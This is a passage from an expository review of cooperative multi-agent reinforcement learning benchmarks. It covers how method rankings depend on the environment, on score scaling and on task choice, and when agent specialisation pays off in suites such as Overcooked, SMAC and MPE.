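The PettingZoo half of this reversal is weaker than it looks because only Cooperative Pong shows a large difference. There, QMIX came close to the maximum of 200 (100 for each player), while MAPPO earned 13. On Pistonball, seven of the eleven methods finished within 1% of the top score, so the task hardly separates good methods. On Entombed Cooperative, the Piraeus team concluded that no method found an effective policy, so the scores of 8.00 and 6.61 both reflect ineffective policies.

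A reader might conclude that MAPPO can't learn to play Pong with a partner. But Terry and colleagues had already trained agents to play the game optimally with PPO, the method on which MAPPO is based. The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Terry and colleagues | The Piraeus team |
|---|---|---|
| Method | PPO, one shared network | MAPPO, one shared network and a central critic |
| Images | greyscale, 96 by 96 pixels | colour, compressed to 512 numbers by a ready-made image network |
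| How agents can detect movement | the last four frames together | a network with memory |
| Settings | tuned | defaults |
| Version of the game | 3 | 5 |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |
| Result | optimal play | 13.22 out of 200 |

The ready-made image network, ResNet18, was frozen, so it did not learn from the agents' experience. This saved a lot of computing, but the agents could only use whatever information ResNet18 preserved about a small moving ball. The Piraeus team measured the effect of this choice in one case, Pistonball, where MAA2C scored 991 with the frozen network and 847 with an image network that learned along with the agents. The choice of image network alone can therefore change a method's score by about 15%. Nobody has made the same comparison for MAPPO on Cooperative Pong.

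The step limit may also have hurt MAPPO. Every method got 5 million steps, but QMIX could train on each stored episode many times, while MAPPO used each batch only a few times. Giving each method equal time would also have been reasonable. On the foraging tasks, QMIX took about eight hours on average and MAPPO two, so MAPPO could have had about four times as many steps in the same time. But on Cooperative Pong, both took about a day and a half, so equal time would not have helped MAPPO.

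The experiment by Terry and colleagues shows that a score of 13 is not a limit of PPO-style learning on this kind of task. It does not show that MAPPO would have matched QMIX with better settings, because they changed several things at once and used an earlier version of the game. The Piraeus team compared packages of method, image network, settings and budget on Cooperative Pong, so their results cannot separate the effects of the parts.

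The foraging half of the reversal has more support. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned their settings for foraging and still found QMIX far behind on large grids. On a 15-by-15 grid with four robots and three items, it scored 0.15 against MAPPO's 0.96, though it had only a tenth of MAPPO's steps. In 2025, with default settings, QMIX had as many steps as MAPPO and five times as many as in 2020, but it still scored almost nothing on the three largest grids. Nobody has tried tuned settings and many steps together.

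### A reversal that appears in several studies

MAA2C and MAPPO give better evidence that the environment matters. They are nearly the same method, except that MAPPO limits how far each update can move the policy.

In the 2020 comparison, MAA2C did at least as well as MAPPO on all seven foraging tasks, and MAPPO did better on all three warehouse tasks. The 2025 comparison used different tasks, budgets and settings. MAA2C did better on six of its seven foraging tasks, and both methods scored zero on the seventh. MAPPO again did better on all three warehouse tasks, though only slightly on one. Both methods learn on-policy, so the tenfold allowance for on-policy methods can't explain the pattern. The two teams used related software, so an error in shared code could have affected both comparisons.

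Khlifi, Singh and colleagues repeated the foraging comparison with ten seeds in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (2023) and found that MAA2C's probability of improvement over MAPPO was close to 1. This is the chance that a random run of method A scores higher than a random run of method B on the same task. To estimate it for one task, researchers compare every run of A with every run of B, counting a tie as half a win. If A's three runs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and B's score 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, A wins six of the nine comparisons, so the estimate is 0.67. They then average the estimates over the tasks.

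Probability of improvement ignores the size of the differences and depends on which tasks are averaged. Suppose A always beats B on one kind of task and always loses on another. With three tasks of the first kind and one of the second, A's probability of improvement is 0.75. With one of the first and three of the second, it is 0.25. A value close to 1 over seven foraging tasks is strong evidence that MAA2C suits foraging better under those settings, but it is not evidence about the warehouse, where the 2020 and 2025 results favour MAPPO.

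Khlifi and colleagues also looked for the cause. On a 15-by-15 foraging task, they measured how random each agent's choices were during training and how much its policy changed with each update. MAA2C's agents kept exploring and changing their policies. MAPPO's agents appeared to get stuck early on a mediocre policy for more than a million steps, and came to favour one movement action. The team suspected that MAPPO's limit on policy updates was responsible. This is plausible, but they used a single seed and did not test whether changing the limit fixed the problem.

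Khlifi and colleagues also questioned whether sparse rewards fully explain the warehouse results. Agents trained with MAPPO relied heavily on one action, while agents trained with IQL did not. They suggested that off-policy methods may rarely find useful examples of that action among their stored episodes. However, the difference in behaviour could also be a result of MAPPO's success. The 2025 results give some independent support to the idea that value decomposition can work with sparse rewards. On the tiny warehouse with four robots, CDS, which builds on the value decomposition method QPLEX, scored 27.37, compared with 17.10 for MAPPO and 0 for QMIX.

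### How the averaging can change the winner

Many papers summarise each method's results on a suite in one number. This requires putting tasks with very different returns on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which method ranks first.

Papoudakis and colleagues rescaled each task separately, giving the worst method 0, the best 1, and the others scores in between. The published averages in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* match a different calculation, which uses one scale for the whole suite, from the lowest return on any task to the highest. Tasks with large returns then dominate the average. Pistonball returns reach about 990 and Cooperative Pong returns reach 200, so going from failure to perfect play at Pong raises a method's score on that task by only about 0.2.

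Recalculating the averages for QMIX and MAPPO from the published returns gives:

| Suite | Scale | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PettingZoo, 3 tasks | one for the suite (published) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| PettingZoo, 3 tasks | one for each task | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Overcooked, 3 tasks | one for the suite (published) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Overcooked, 3 tasks | one for each task | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The separate scales increase QMIX's lead in PettingZoo from small to large, but in Overcooked they change a slight lead for QMIX into a clear lead for MAPPO.

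Scaling each task separately can also inflate scores on tasks where every method failed. In the third kitchen, where the cooks share a ring-shaped corridor, no method learned to cook. The best average return was 0.13, less than one soup in 100 episodes, and MAPPO's was 0.07. Because the scale runs from the worst method to the best, MAPPO got 0.54 on this task. Without the third kitchen, MAPPO's average would be 0.49 and QMIX's 0.31, so MAPPO would still lead, but by less.

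Neither scale is correct in general. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether it reflects broad success, one task with large numbers, or noise on a task that no method solved. The returns for each task, which the Piraeus team published, show which it is.

### Methods that had done well on SMAC

Four of the eleven methods add an exploration mechanism to an existing method. They give agents an intrinsic reward, a bonus calculated by the learning program itself, to make them try things that the environment does not yet reward. EMC bases the bonus on curiosity. MASER picks promising situations from stored episodes and rewards agents for reaching them. EOI rewards agents for behaving in recognisably individual ways, and CDS encourages agents to differ while still sharing useful experience. All four had reached state-of-the-art results on SMAC, Google Research Football or both.

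Sparse tasks are where such bonuses ought to help most. Comparing each method with the one it builds on gives a mixed picture:

| Method | Builds on | 8-by-8 foraging, without → with the addition | Tiny warehouse, 4 robots, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMC | QPLEX | 0.63 → 0.00 | 11.73 → 0.00 |
| MASER | QMIX | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| EOI | MAA2C | 0.98 → 0.00 | 6.87 → 12.09 |
| CDS | QPLEX | 0.63 → 0.00 | 11.73 → 27.37 |

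All four exploration methods scored zero on a foraging task that QMIX and MAA2C almost solved. But CDS was among the best methods in the warehouse and on Simple Spread, and MASER had the highest score on the smaller Pressure Plate task. The Piraeus team concluded that exploration methods mostly underperform, except for CDS. They suspected that EMC and MASER fail because both use Q-values to decide what to explore, and Q-values are misleading when agents have hardly ever earned a reward.

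These results do not show that the ideas behind the methods are bad. The team took each method's settings from its original paper, where they had usually been chosen for SMAC or football. An intrinsic bonus whose size suits a task with frequent rewards, for example, may outweigh the occasional reward in foraging. With new settings, some of the zero scores might improve. The pairs in the table also differ in more than the added mechanism, such as in network size.

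The results do show that these methods, as published, did not carry over to new environments. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem environment overfitting, using a 2011 definition from work on single-agent learning. A method has overfitted an environment if it does well there but badly over the wider range of environments it is meant for. So a method that wins StarCraft battles but fails at foraging has overfitted if its developers present it as a general way to explore, but not if they developed it to win StarCraft battles.

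The Piraeus team did not run SMAC, so the evidence that these methods were ever ahead comes from other papers, which used different software and tuning. A better-controlled test would run every method on both kinds of environment and tune it equally on each.

### Seventy-five papers and six maps

Gorsane and colleagues collected 75 papers on cooperative MARL accepted at conferences between 2016 and 2022, and recorded by hand how each one tested its methods. Many used a single environment, usually SMAC or MPE. SMAC offers 23 maps, but papers typically reported only a few, with no agreed set, so researchers could choose their maps after seeing the results.

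The maps also left less and less room for improvement. Gorsane and colleagues looked up the highest win rate in each year on 14 popular maps. By 2021 it was at or near 100% on most maps and still 80–90% on only a few. New methods could hardly show an advantage on the solved maps, so claims of progress depended on the few others.

Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data from the original SMAC paper to show how the choice of maps can affect results. The data covered five runs each of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. On all 14, the original conclusion held, with QMIX performing better than VDN and learning faster. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common selection in the literature, there was no difference in performance between QMIX and VDN, and VDN learned faster.

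The methods, code and runs were unchanged. However, this is only one of 3,003 possible sets of six maps, and Gorsane and colleagues do not say how many of the others would also have erased QMIX's lead. Their result shows that a reasonable-looking selection can erase the lead, but not how often this happens. It also does not show that VDN and QMIX are equal. SMAC's developers also chose the 14 maps.

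Reported results for the same method can differ even on the same map. Gorsane and colleagues compared the win rates that different papers had reported for QMIX, the most popular method in their collection, and found large differences on several maps. On MMM2, they traced part of the variation to differences in environment version and training length. Papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they reported, still gave different win rates for QMIX. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on which paper's QMIX result it is compared with.

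*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC was still by far the most common environment, followed by MPE, while foraging and the warehouse remained rare. Reported results for QMIX still varied widely except on easy maps. Researchers were using fewer of SMAC's easy maps, which Singh and colleagues welcomed. This makes the tests harder, but a paper that uses only hard StarCraft maps still tests only StarCraft battles. The data end in 2022, so they do not cover later changes in practice.

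### Why more seeds do not settle it

Running more seeds is a common response to doubtful results. It reduces the uncertainty that comes from random variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

Suppose researchers want to know how much better method A is than method B over a wide range of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true gap between A and B on task *i*, written *dᵢ*, is the average gap they would find with an unlimited number of seeds. They want the average of *dᵢ* over the whole range of tasks, and σ²(task) is the variance of *dᵢ* over that range.

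On each task, the researchers see *dᵢ* only through a limited number of runs. One run of A and one of B give a gap equal to *dᵢ* plus some noise with variance σ²(seed). Averaging over *n* seeds divides the variance of the noise by *n*. The researchers then average over *k* tasks, which divides both variances by *k*. If they drew the tasks at random and independently, the variance of their final estimate is

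σ²(task)/k + σ²(seed)/(kn).

The number of seeds, *n*, appears only in the second term, so adding more seeds does not change the first.

In a made-up but plausible example, the gap between A and B has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3 from task to task and 0.1 from seed to seed. The standard error, the square root of the variance above, is the typical size of the error in the final estimate.

| Tasks (*k*) | Seeds (*n*) | Runs per method | Variance from tasks | Variance from seeds | Standard error |
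|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.0225 | 0.0005 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.0225 | 0.00005 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.0056 | 0.0001 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 0.071 |

Using ten times as many seeds reduces the error by about 1%, while using four times as many tasks halves it. If A's true advantage is 0.1, a study with four tasks has little chance of detecting it however many seeds it uses. Reducing the error to half the advantage would take about 37 tasks with five seeds each. The last row shows that spreading the first row's 20 runs over 20 tasks would give a smaller error, though with one seed per task the researchers could conclude little about any single task.

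A spread of 0.3 between tasks is not extreme. On the seven foraging tasks in the 2025 comparison, the gap between QMIX and MAPPO ranged from 0.30 in QMIX's favour to 0.56 in MAPPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.34, even though these tasks all belong to one environment. A small part of that standard deviation comes from the random seeds.

More seeds are useful if the claim is only about the tasks in the study. If the claim is that A beats B on these four tasks, the variance between tasks does not add to the standard error, because the claim does not extend to other tasks. The standard error is then 0.022 with five seeds and 0.007 with 50. A confidence interval that reflects only the variation between seeds applies only to this narrower claim, but readers may easily assume that it covers other tasks too.

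Environment overfitting can arise without any dishonesty. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of its method that are equally good on average over the whole range of tasks, but each does better on some tasks than on others, with the same spread of 0.3. The team tests them on four maps and publishes the best. An average over four tasks has a spread of 0.15, and the best of 20 such averages typically lies about 1.9 spreads above the mean. The winner will therefore lead the average variant by about 0.28 on these maps, with no advantage elsewhere. Running more seeds on the same four maps would confirm the lead, because it is real on those maps.

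The formula assumes that researchers draw their tasks at random from the range they care about, but real suites aren't built this way. Developers include interesting tasks that run fast enough and that existing methods can partly solve. Researchers then pick from the suite, sometimes after seeing results. The formula does not correct for either kind of selection, so the errors in the table are better read as a minimum.

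Tasks from one environment also tend to resemble each other. The three largest foraging grids all favoured MAPPO over QMIX by 0.39 to 0.56, and counting them as three independent results overstates the evidence. To account for this, the example's spread of 0.3 can be split into a part that all tasks in an environment share, say 0.25, and a part of about 0.17 that differs between its tasks. With 16 tasks and five seeds, the standard error is then about 0.25 if all the tasks come from one environment, 0.13 if they come from four, and 0.076 if each comes from a different one. Under these assumptions, four tasks from four different environments, with a standard error of 0.152, would give a better estimate of a method's general performance on cooperative tasks than 16 SMAC maps.

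## What can these environments show about specialisation?

Researchers also use multi-agent environments to test whether a team does better when its members take different roles. The answer depends on the environment, as does the ranking of methods. For some tasks, researchers can predict whether different roles will help from the reward or the layout, before they train any agents.

### Different behaviour and different networks

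Agents specialise when they behave differently from each other, for example when one cook fetches all the onions and the other serves all the soups. They can do this with identical neural networks, and agents with different networks can behave alike. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, call a difference in networks neural heterogeneity and a difference in what agents do behavioural heterogeneity.

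Agents that share one network can take different roles if their inputs differ. Suppose two robots both follow the rule "if your partner is on your right, go to the left goal, and otherwise go to the right goal". They can end up at different goals even though they have the same policy. A label that identifies the agent can have the same effect, as can the inverted colours in Terry and colleagues' version of Cooperative Pong.

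Agents with separate networks may still learn the same behaviour. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained two chasers with separate networks to catch a fleeing agent, and both simply ran after it.

Agents that share a network and receive the same input can act differently only by chance. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) warn in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in extreme cases, the loss from sharing a network grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, suppose there are two buttons, and the first half of a team must press one while the second half presses the other. Either half can take either button, and the agents have nothing to observe. Identical agents can do no better than choose at random, and only 2 of the 2ⁿ possible combinations succeed for a team of n agents. Four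 agents therefore succeed one time in 8, and ten agents one time in 512. Agents with separate networks could succeed every time.

Sharing a network improves sample efficiency, meaning that agents learn more from a given amount of experience. Separate networks make it easier for agents to behave differently, but each learns from only one agent's experience and has to learn even the skills that all agents need.

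### Measuring how much agents differ

One way to measure specialisation is to compare what the agents did. Researchers who studied it in Overcooked counted how often each cook did each of seven things, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each action for the two cooks, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

JSD = H((P₁ + P₂)/2) − ½H(P₁) − ½H(P₂),

where H is the entropy in bits. The result is 0 if both cooks have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no action in common.

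To simplify, suppose there are only two kinds of action, and one cook spends 75% of its actions on fetching and 25% on serving, while the other does the reverse. Their combined actions are half fetching and half serving, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each cook's own mix has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is the difference, 0.19. The Overcooked study classed a pair as specialists at a divergence of 0.5 or more, which in this example would take a split of about 89% to 11%.

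Bettini and colleagues used a different measure, System Neural Diversity, which compares how agents would respond to the same situation. For each observation in a set taken from training, it computes every agent's distribution of actions and the Wasserstein distance between each pair of distributions, which is roughly how far one has to move to become the other. It then averages these distances over all observations and pairs of agents. If one agent would always push left with force 1 for a given observation and another would always push right with force 1, their distance for that observation is 2.

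The two measures can give conflicting results for the same team. The robots that follow one rule to different goals have a System Neural Diversity of zero, because they would do the same thing in the same position, but a measure based on where they went would class them as specialists. Two cooks who each make whole soups, with the second starting when the first is halfway through, have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about zero, although they do different things at almost every moment. A claim that agents "learned to specialise" therefore needs to name the measure. Neither measure shows whether the difference helped the team.

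### Which rewards make specialists worthwhile

Amir and colleagues asked how much more reward a team can earn if its members may act differently. They considered *N* agents that divide their effort among *M* tasks. Agent *i* puts effort rᵢⱼ into task *j*, and its efforts add up to at most 1. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the task scores into the team's reward:

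R = U(T(a₁), …, T(a_M)),

where aⱼ lists every agent's effort on task *j*. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward for any team minus the best reward for a team whose members all divide their effort in the same way.

Suppose two robots have to inspect two sites. Each site's score is the largest effort either robot puts into it (the inner maximum), and the reward is the mean of the two scores. If both robots put effort *c* into the first site and 1 − *c* into the second, the scores are *c* and 1 − *c*, so the reward is 1/2 whatever *c* is. If each robot puts all its effort into a different site, both scores are 1 and so is the reward. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

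Now suppose that only the scoring rule changes, so that a site's score is the average effort of the two robots (inner mean). With one robot at each site, each score is the average of 1 and 0, so the reward is 1/2. Identical robots also earn 1/2, so the gain is zero.

The gain also depends on whether an agent can split its effort between tasks. The table shows the gains for two agents and two tasks, calculated from Amir and colleagues' general formulas. The first number in each cell is for agents that can split their effort, and the second is for agents that must choose one task.

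| Outer function | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Mean | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The difference is clearest in the cell with an outer minimum and an inner mean. Identical agents that can split their effort give half to each task and score as well as specialised agents. If each agent has to choose one task, both choose the same one, so the other task scores zero and the team does too.

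Amir and colleagues proved a general rule for agents that can split their effort. The rule depends on how the inner function changes as effort becomes more uneven. With the sum of squares, two agents that each put in 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while an agent that puts in 1 and a partner that puts in nothing score 1. A function is Schur-convex if, like this one, it never falls when the same total effort is split more unevenly. It is Schur-concave if it never rises, as with the sum of square roots, which gives 1.41 for the even split and 1 for the uneven one.

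If the inner functions are Schur-concave, the heterogeneity gain is zero, because a team of identical agents can always do at least as well as any team of specialists. Replacing each specialist's efforts with the team's average keeps the total effort on every task the same but spreads it evenly, so no score falls.

Suppose instead that the inner functions are strictly Schur-convex, so that a more uneven split of the same total effort always raises a task's score, and that every rise in a task's score raises the reward. If the best team of identical agents divides its effort among several tasks, its members could raise the scores by each concentrating on fewer tasks while keeping the total effort on each task the same. The gain from specialisation is then positive. It can be zero only if identical agents do best when they all put all their effort into the same task.

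An outer function that favours uneven scores can produce this exception. With an outer maximum, for example, one high score is enough, and identical agents can get it by all working on the same task. Amir and colleagues proved that the gain is zero for strictly Schur-convex outer functions when the task scores always add up to the same total. Diversity helps most when each task needs one committed agent and the team must cover every task.

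Simple Spread has this kind of reward. Only the agent nearest to a landmark affects that landmark's part of the shared reward (the inner maximum), and the parts are added up (the outer sum).

The theory assumes that agents are equally capable, and Amir and colleagues note that specialisation is often trivially necessary when they are not. It also covers only the reward, leaving out obstacles, travel and everything else that determines which efforts the agents can make.

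### Tests with learning agents

Amir and colleagues first tested the theory on a one-step game with no observations, in which four agents divided their effort among four tasks. They used MAPPO to train one team with separate networks and one with a shared network, and took the difference in reward as the gain. When agents had to choose one task, the gains matched the theory exactly. When they could split their effort, the two gains that the theory predicted would be 0.75 were 0.69 and 0.72.

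The team then moved to three environments in which agents have to act over many steps:

- In **Multi-goal-capture**, agents move towards goals. With two goals, an agent standing on one puts effort 1 into it, and an agent midway between them puts 1/2 into each.
- In **Tag**, two chasers pursue two scripted escapees among obstacles. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee and 0 otherwise.
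- In **Football**, one agent should attack while the other blocks an opponent. The researchers added their reward to the environment's usual one, so the theory covers only part of the total.

The table gives the average gain and the standard deviation across seeds. Rewards have different scales in the three environments, so gains are comparable only within a column.

| Outer and inner function | Multi-goal-capture | Tag | Football |
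|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Mean, maximum | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Minimum, mean | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | not tested |
| Mean, mean | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

The results mostly fit the theory. An outer minimum with an inner mean gave a clear gain in Tag, where a chaser either catches an escapee or doesn't, and no gain in Multi-goal-capture, where agents can split their effort. The gain of 0.36 in Tag is the weakest result. Amir and colleagues count it as positive, but the standard deviation is four times as large, so nine seeds are too few to distinguish it from zero.

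Some of the measured gains were negative. In a version of the single-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, separate networks scored 0.75 lower than a shared one when all agents had to choose the same task. A true heterogeneity gain can't be negative, because a team whose members may differ is also free to behave alike. The measured gains were negative because agents with separate networks took longer to converge on one task. Amir and colleagues found that further training brought these gains up to zero. With a fixed amount of training, the measured gain therefore reflects both the benefit of different behaviour and the slower learning of separate networks.

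The gain from using separate networks also depends on what the agents can see. In Multi-goal-capture, the agents at first saw only the goals. With an outer minimum and an inner maximum, agents that shared a network went to the midpoint between the two goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. Amir and colleagues then gave the agents a sensor that detected nearby teammates, and increased its range from 0 to 0.35. The gain shrank as the range increased, because agents that shared a network could use each other's positions to choose different goals.

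A near-zero gain from separate networks can therefore mean that the task doesn't reward different behaviour, or that agents sharing a network can already behave differently. The second explanation probably applies to Simple Spread, where each agent sees the others' positions. Comparing shared and separate networks would then suggest that different behaviour is unimportant, even though three agents that behave alike can't solve the task.

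These experiments test the theory's logic well, because the researchers changed only the reward. They are weaker evidence about existing benchmarks, since the researchers wrote the rewards to fit the theory.

Amir and colleagues also built Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), a program that searches for rewards under which diversity improves a team's returns. HetGPS trains two teams in the same environment, one with separate networks and one with a shared network, and periodically changes the environment's settings in the direction that increases the difference between their returns. It finds this direction by backpropagating through the simulation, which requires a differentiable simulator.

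In the test on Multi-goal-capture, HetGPS could adjust one number in the inner function and one in the outer function. Each number sets the weights of an average, which is the ordinary mean at zero and approaches the maximum at large positive values and the minimum at large negative values. Starting from zero, HetGPS moved the inner function towards the maximum and the outer function towards the minimum, in line with the theory. In three runs that started with the inner number at −5 and the outer number at 5, the inner number still ended up positive and the outer number negative, at about 23 and −17 on average.

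HetGPS can also minimise the gain, so a designer could keep the same moving agents and goals and, by adjusting two numbers, make specialists either essential or pointless on the benchmark.

### Shared and separate networks on the standard suites

Zhong and colleagues compared methods with and without shared networks on existing benchmark suites. Their main method, HAPPO, gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one after another, so each can account for the changes others have just made. They compared it with MAPPO, which used one shared network in most of these tests.

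The largest difference between HAPPO and MAPPO was in multi-agent MuJoCo, on a simulated humanoid whose 17 agents control different parts of the body. MAPPO learned nothing useful, while HAPPO learned to make the humanoid walk. HAPPO generally did slightly better on five tasks with fewer agents. In Speaker–Listener, the two agents' roles are so different that Zhong and colleagues gave MAPPO separate networks too.

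Results on SMAC were different. On ten hard maps, MAPPO's median win rate was higher than HAPPO's on eight, mostly by a few percentage points. HATRPO, a close relative of HAPPO that also uses separate networks, beat MAPPO on five of the ten and tied on two. Most of SMAC's soldiers are alike, so one network can control all of them.

On SMACv2, HAPPO was slightly ahead on the three maps with five soldiers a side. On the two maps with ten soldiers against ten or eleven, MAPPO won 37.5% and 29.7% of battles, compared with 28.4% and 16.2% for HAPPO. SMACv2's teams are random, so each of HAPPO's separate networks has to learn to play every type of soldier. This may explain why sharing one network helped MAPPO on the larger maps.

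These comparisons can't isolate the effect of sharing networks, because HAPPO and MAPPO also update the agents differently. Zhong and colleagues tested separate networks and one-by-one updates in random order individually, and concluded that both were crucial to HAPPO's performance. Most of the comparisons used only three seeds or a few more.

Bettini and colleagues' method, Diversity Control (DiCo), varies diversity more finely than choosing between one network and several. Each agent's policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. DiCo measures the System Neural Diversity of the individual parts and rescales them to the level the researchers have chosen. If the measured diversity is 0.5 and the target is 2, it multiplies the individual parts by 4. At a target of zero, all agents follow the same policy.

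In Dispersion, four agents start at the same place and have to eat four pieces of food. Agents with a diversity of zero moved as a group from one piece to the next. Agents with separate networks and no diversity target did better, although two of them sometimes went for the same piece. Agents with a high diversity target learned the best policy, and learned it faster. In Reverse Transport, however, Bettini and colleagues improved training by setting diversity lower than separate networks reached on their own.

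The results for Tag with two chasers and one escapee show that comparing shared and separate networks can miss the value of specialisation. The two gave similar rewards, but the separate networks had reached a diversity of only 0.3. When Bettini and colleagues set the diversity target to 0.6, the reward almost doubled, and the chasers learned to trap the escapee from two sides and cut off its escape. Ordinary training had not found this useful specialisation. The escapee stopped learning after the first 3 million steps, so some of the improvement may be specific to that one opponent.

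### How a kitchen's layout affects specialisation

In Overcooked, a team earns the same reward for a soup in every kitchen, so the theory of rewards can't explain why cooks specialise in one kitchen and not in another. The Overcooked researchers looked for an explanation in how much of the work two cooks can do at once. They adapted Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job runs when several processors share it. If a fraction *f* of the job can run *s* times as fast and the rest can't run any faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

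S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

For the kitchen, the researchers split the job into subtasks. Write fᵢ for subtask *i*'s share of the total time and Cᵢ for the number of cooks who can do it at once. If *N* cooks each make whole soups, the speed-up over a single cook is

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / min(N, Cᵢ)).

A soup with one onion has four subtasks: taking the onion to the pot, cooking, taking a bowl to the pot, and taking the soup to the counter. If each takes a quarter of one cook's time and only the pot can limit the cooks, then with one pot, two cooks can share every subtask except cooking. They need 3 × (0.25/2) + 0.25 = 0.625 of the time one cook needs, a speed-up of 1.6. With two pots they can share the cooking too, so they need 4 × (0.25/2) = 0.5 of the time, a speed-up of 2.0.

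When the speed-up is close to 2, two generalists are already about as fast as they can be, so dividing the work gains little. The lower the speed-up, the more the cooks get in each other's way and the stronger the case for specialists. Narrow passages limit the cooks in the same way as a single pot. In the experiments, each subtask's share of the time was estimated from the distance a cook has to walk.

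The formula can make generalists look slower than they are. In the example with one pot, two cooks who start half a soup apart would never need the pot at the same time, so their speed-up could be 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that the model assumes subtasks follow one another without overlapping. The model also leaves out cooks who switch roles.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers trained pairs of agents with separate networks in 3,200 kitchens, which combined 14 floor plans with different stations and five recipes. They ran five seeds for each kitchen and analysed the one with the highest reward. About 75% of the pairs were specialists. The correlation between predicted speed-up and specialisation was −0.49, so pairs tended to specialise less where generalists could work faster. The average divergence was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two.

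The researchers also used the predicted speed-up to classify pairs as specialists or generalists. They were right 74.2% of the time, about as often as they would have been by always guessing "specialist".

The kitchens in the first experiment varied in size, and pairs in larger kitchens specialised more. The second experiment therefore used only 5-by-5 grids, with six layouts, one or two pots and three recipes. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and 58% of the pairs specialised. The average divergence was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. This time the classification was right in 90.9% of cases, which would fit one mistake in a test set of 11. The correlation and the effect of the second pot are better evidence for the model than the classification accuracy.

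The third experiment tested the effect of size directly. The researchers added empty space to a kitchen in seven steps and trained ten pairs of agents at each size. The added space did not change the best policy for making soup with three onions, which was for both cooks to work as generalists. In one version, the agents could explore the added space, and in the other they could not reach it.

| Three-onion soup | Smallest kitchen | Largest, with more space to explore | Largest, with added space out of reach |
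|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | 13.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

When the agents could explore the added space, specialisation rose with kitchen size (a correlation of 0.75) and reward fell (−0.86). The agents became specialists in kitchens where generalists would have earned more. The researchers suggest that a specialist has less to learn, because it can stick to a few routes and stations. A division of labour can therefore be a sign that training has not reached the best policy.

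The evidence for this is modest. Each correlation comes from seven kitchen sizes, and the one for specialisation is barely significant (p = 0.0498). When the added space was out of reach, specialisation did not rise steadily with size, although it was higher in every larger kitchen than in the smallest. For soup with one onion, specialisation rose with the space to explore, but the reward did not reliably change.

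### How a suite can settle the answer in advance

The Overcooked study also applied its model to SMAC and MPE, chosen as opposite extremes. In SMAC, all the soldiers can attack at once, so the model predicts generalists. In MPE, there is room for only one agent at each part of the task, so it predicts specialists. The measured specialisation was close to the prediction in both suites.

A study that used only SMAC would therefore find little benefit in giving agents different roles, and might conclude that one shared network is enough for cooperation, whereas a study that used only MPE would find that teams need specialists. Both findings would be correct for the tasks tested, but neither would justify a claim about cooperation in general.

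The same problem affects the evaluation of methods that encourage agents to differ. Such a method has an advantage on Dispersion and a disadvantage on Reverse Transport, regardless of whether it is a good way to produce useful differences. Its average score over a suite therefore depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the developers included.

Even one environment can support both answers. Amir and colleagues applied their theory to Level-Based Foraging with equally skilled robots. Suppose there are four robots and four items. If one robot is enough to collect an item, a team that spreads out can collect four items in one step, while a team that goes to one place collects one. If each item takes two robots, two pairs can collect two items, while a single group still collects one. If each item takes all four robots, spreading out earns nothing and the heterogeneity gain is zero. A paper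 using Level-Based Foraging could therefore find that agents need to split up or stay together, depending on the item levels.

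## Do trained agents cope with new partners, layouts or tasks?

Two agents that have learned to cook together in one Overcooked kitchen could be tested in a kitchen with the pot in another corner, with a partner from a different training run, or on a different game such as Hanabi. Papers call success on any of these tests "generalisation", although an agent can pass one and fail the others.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example of a test |
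|---|---|---|
| The layout or starting state | rules, reward and partners | SMACv2's random teams and positions |
| The partner | rules, reward and layout | pairing agents from separate training runs |
| The game | little or nothing | an Overcooked agent that has to play Hanabi |

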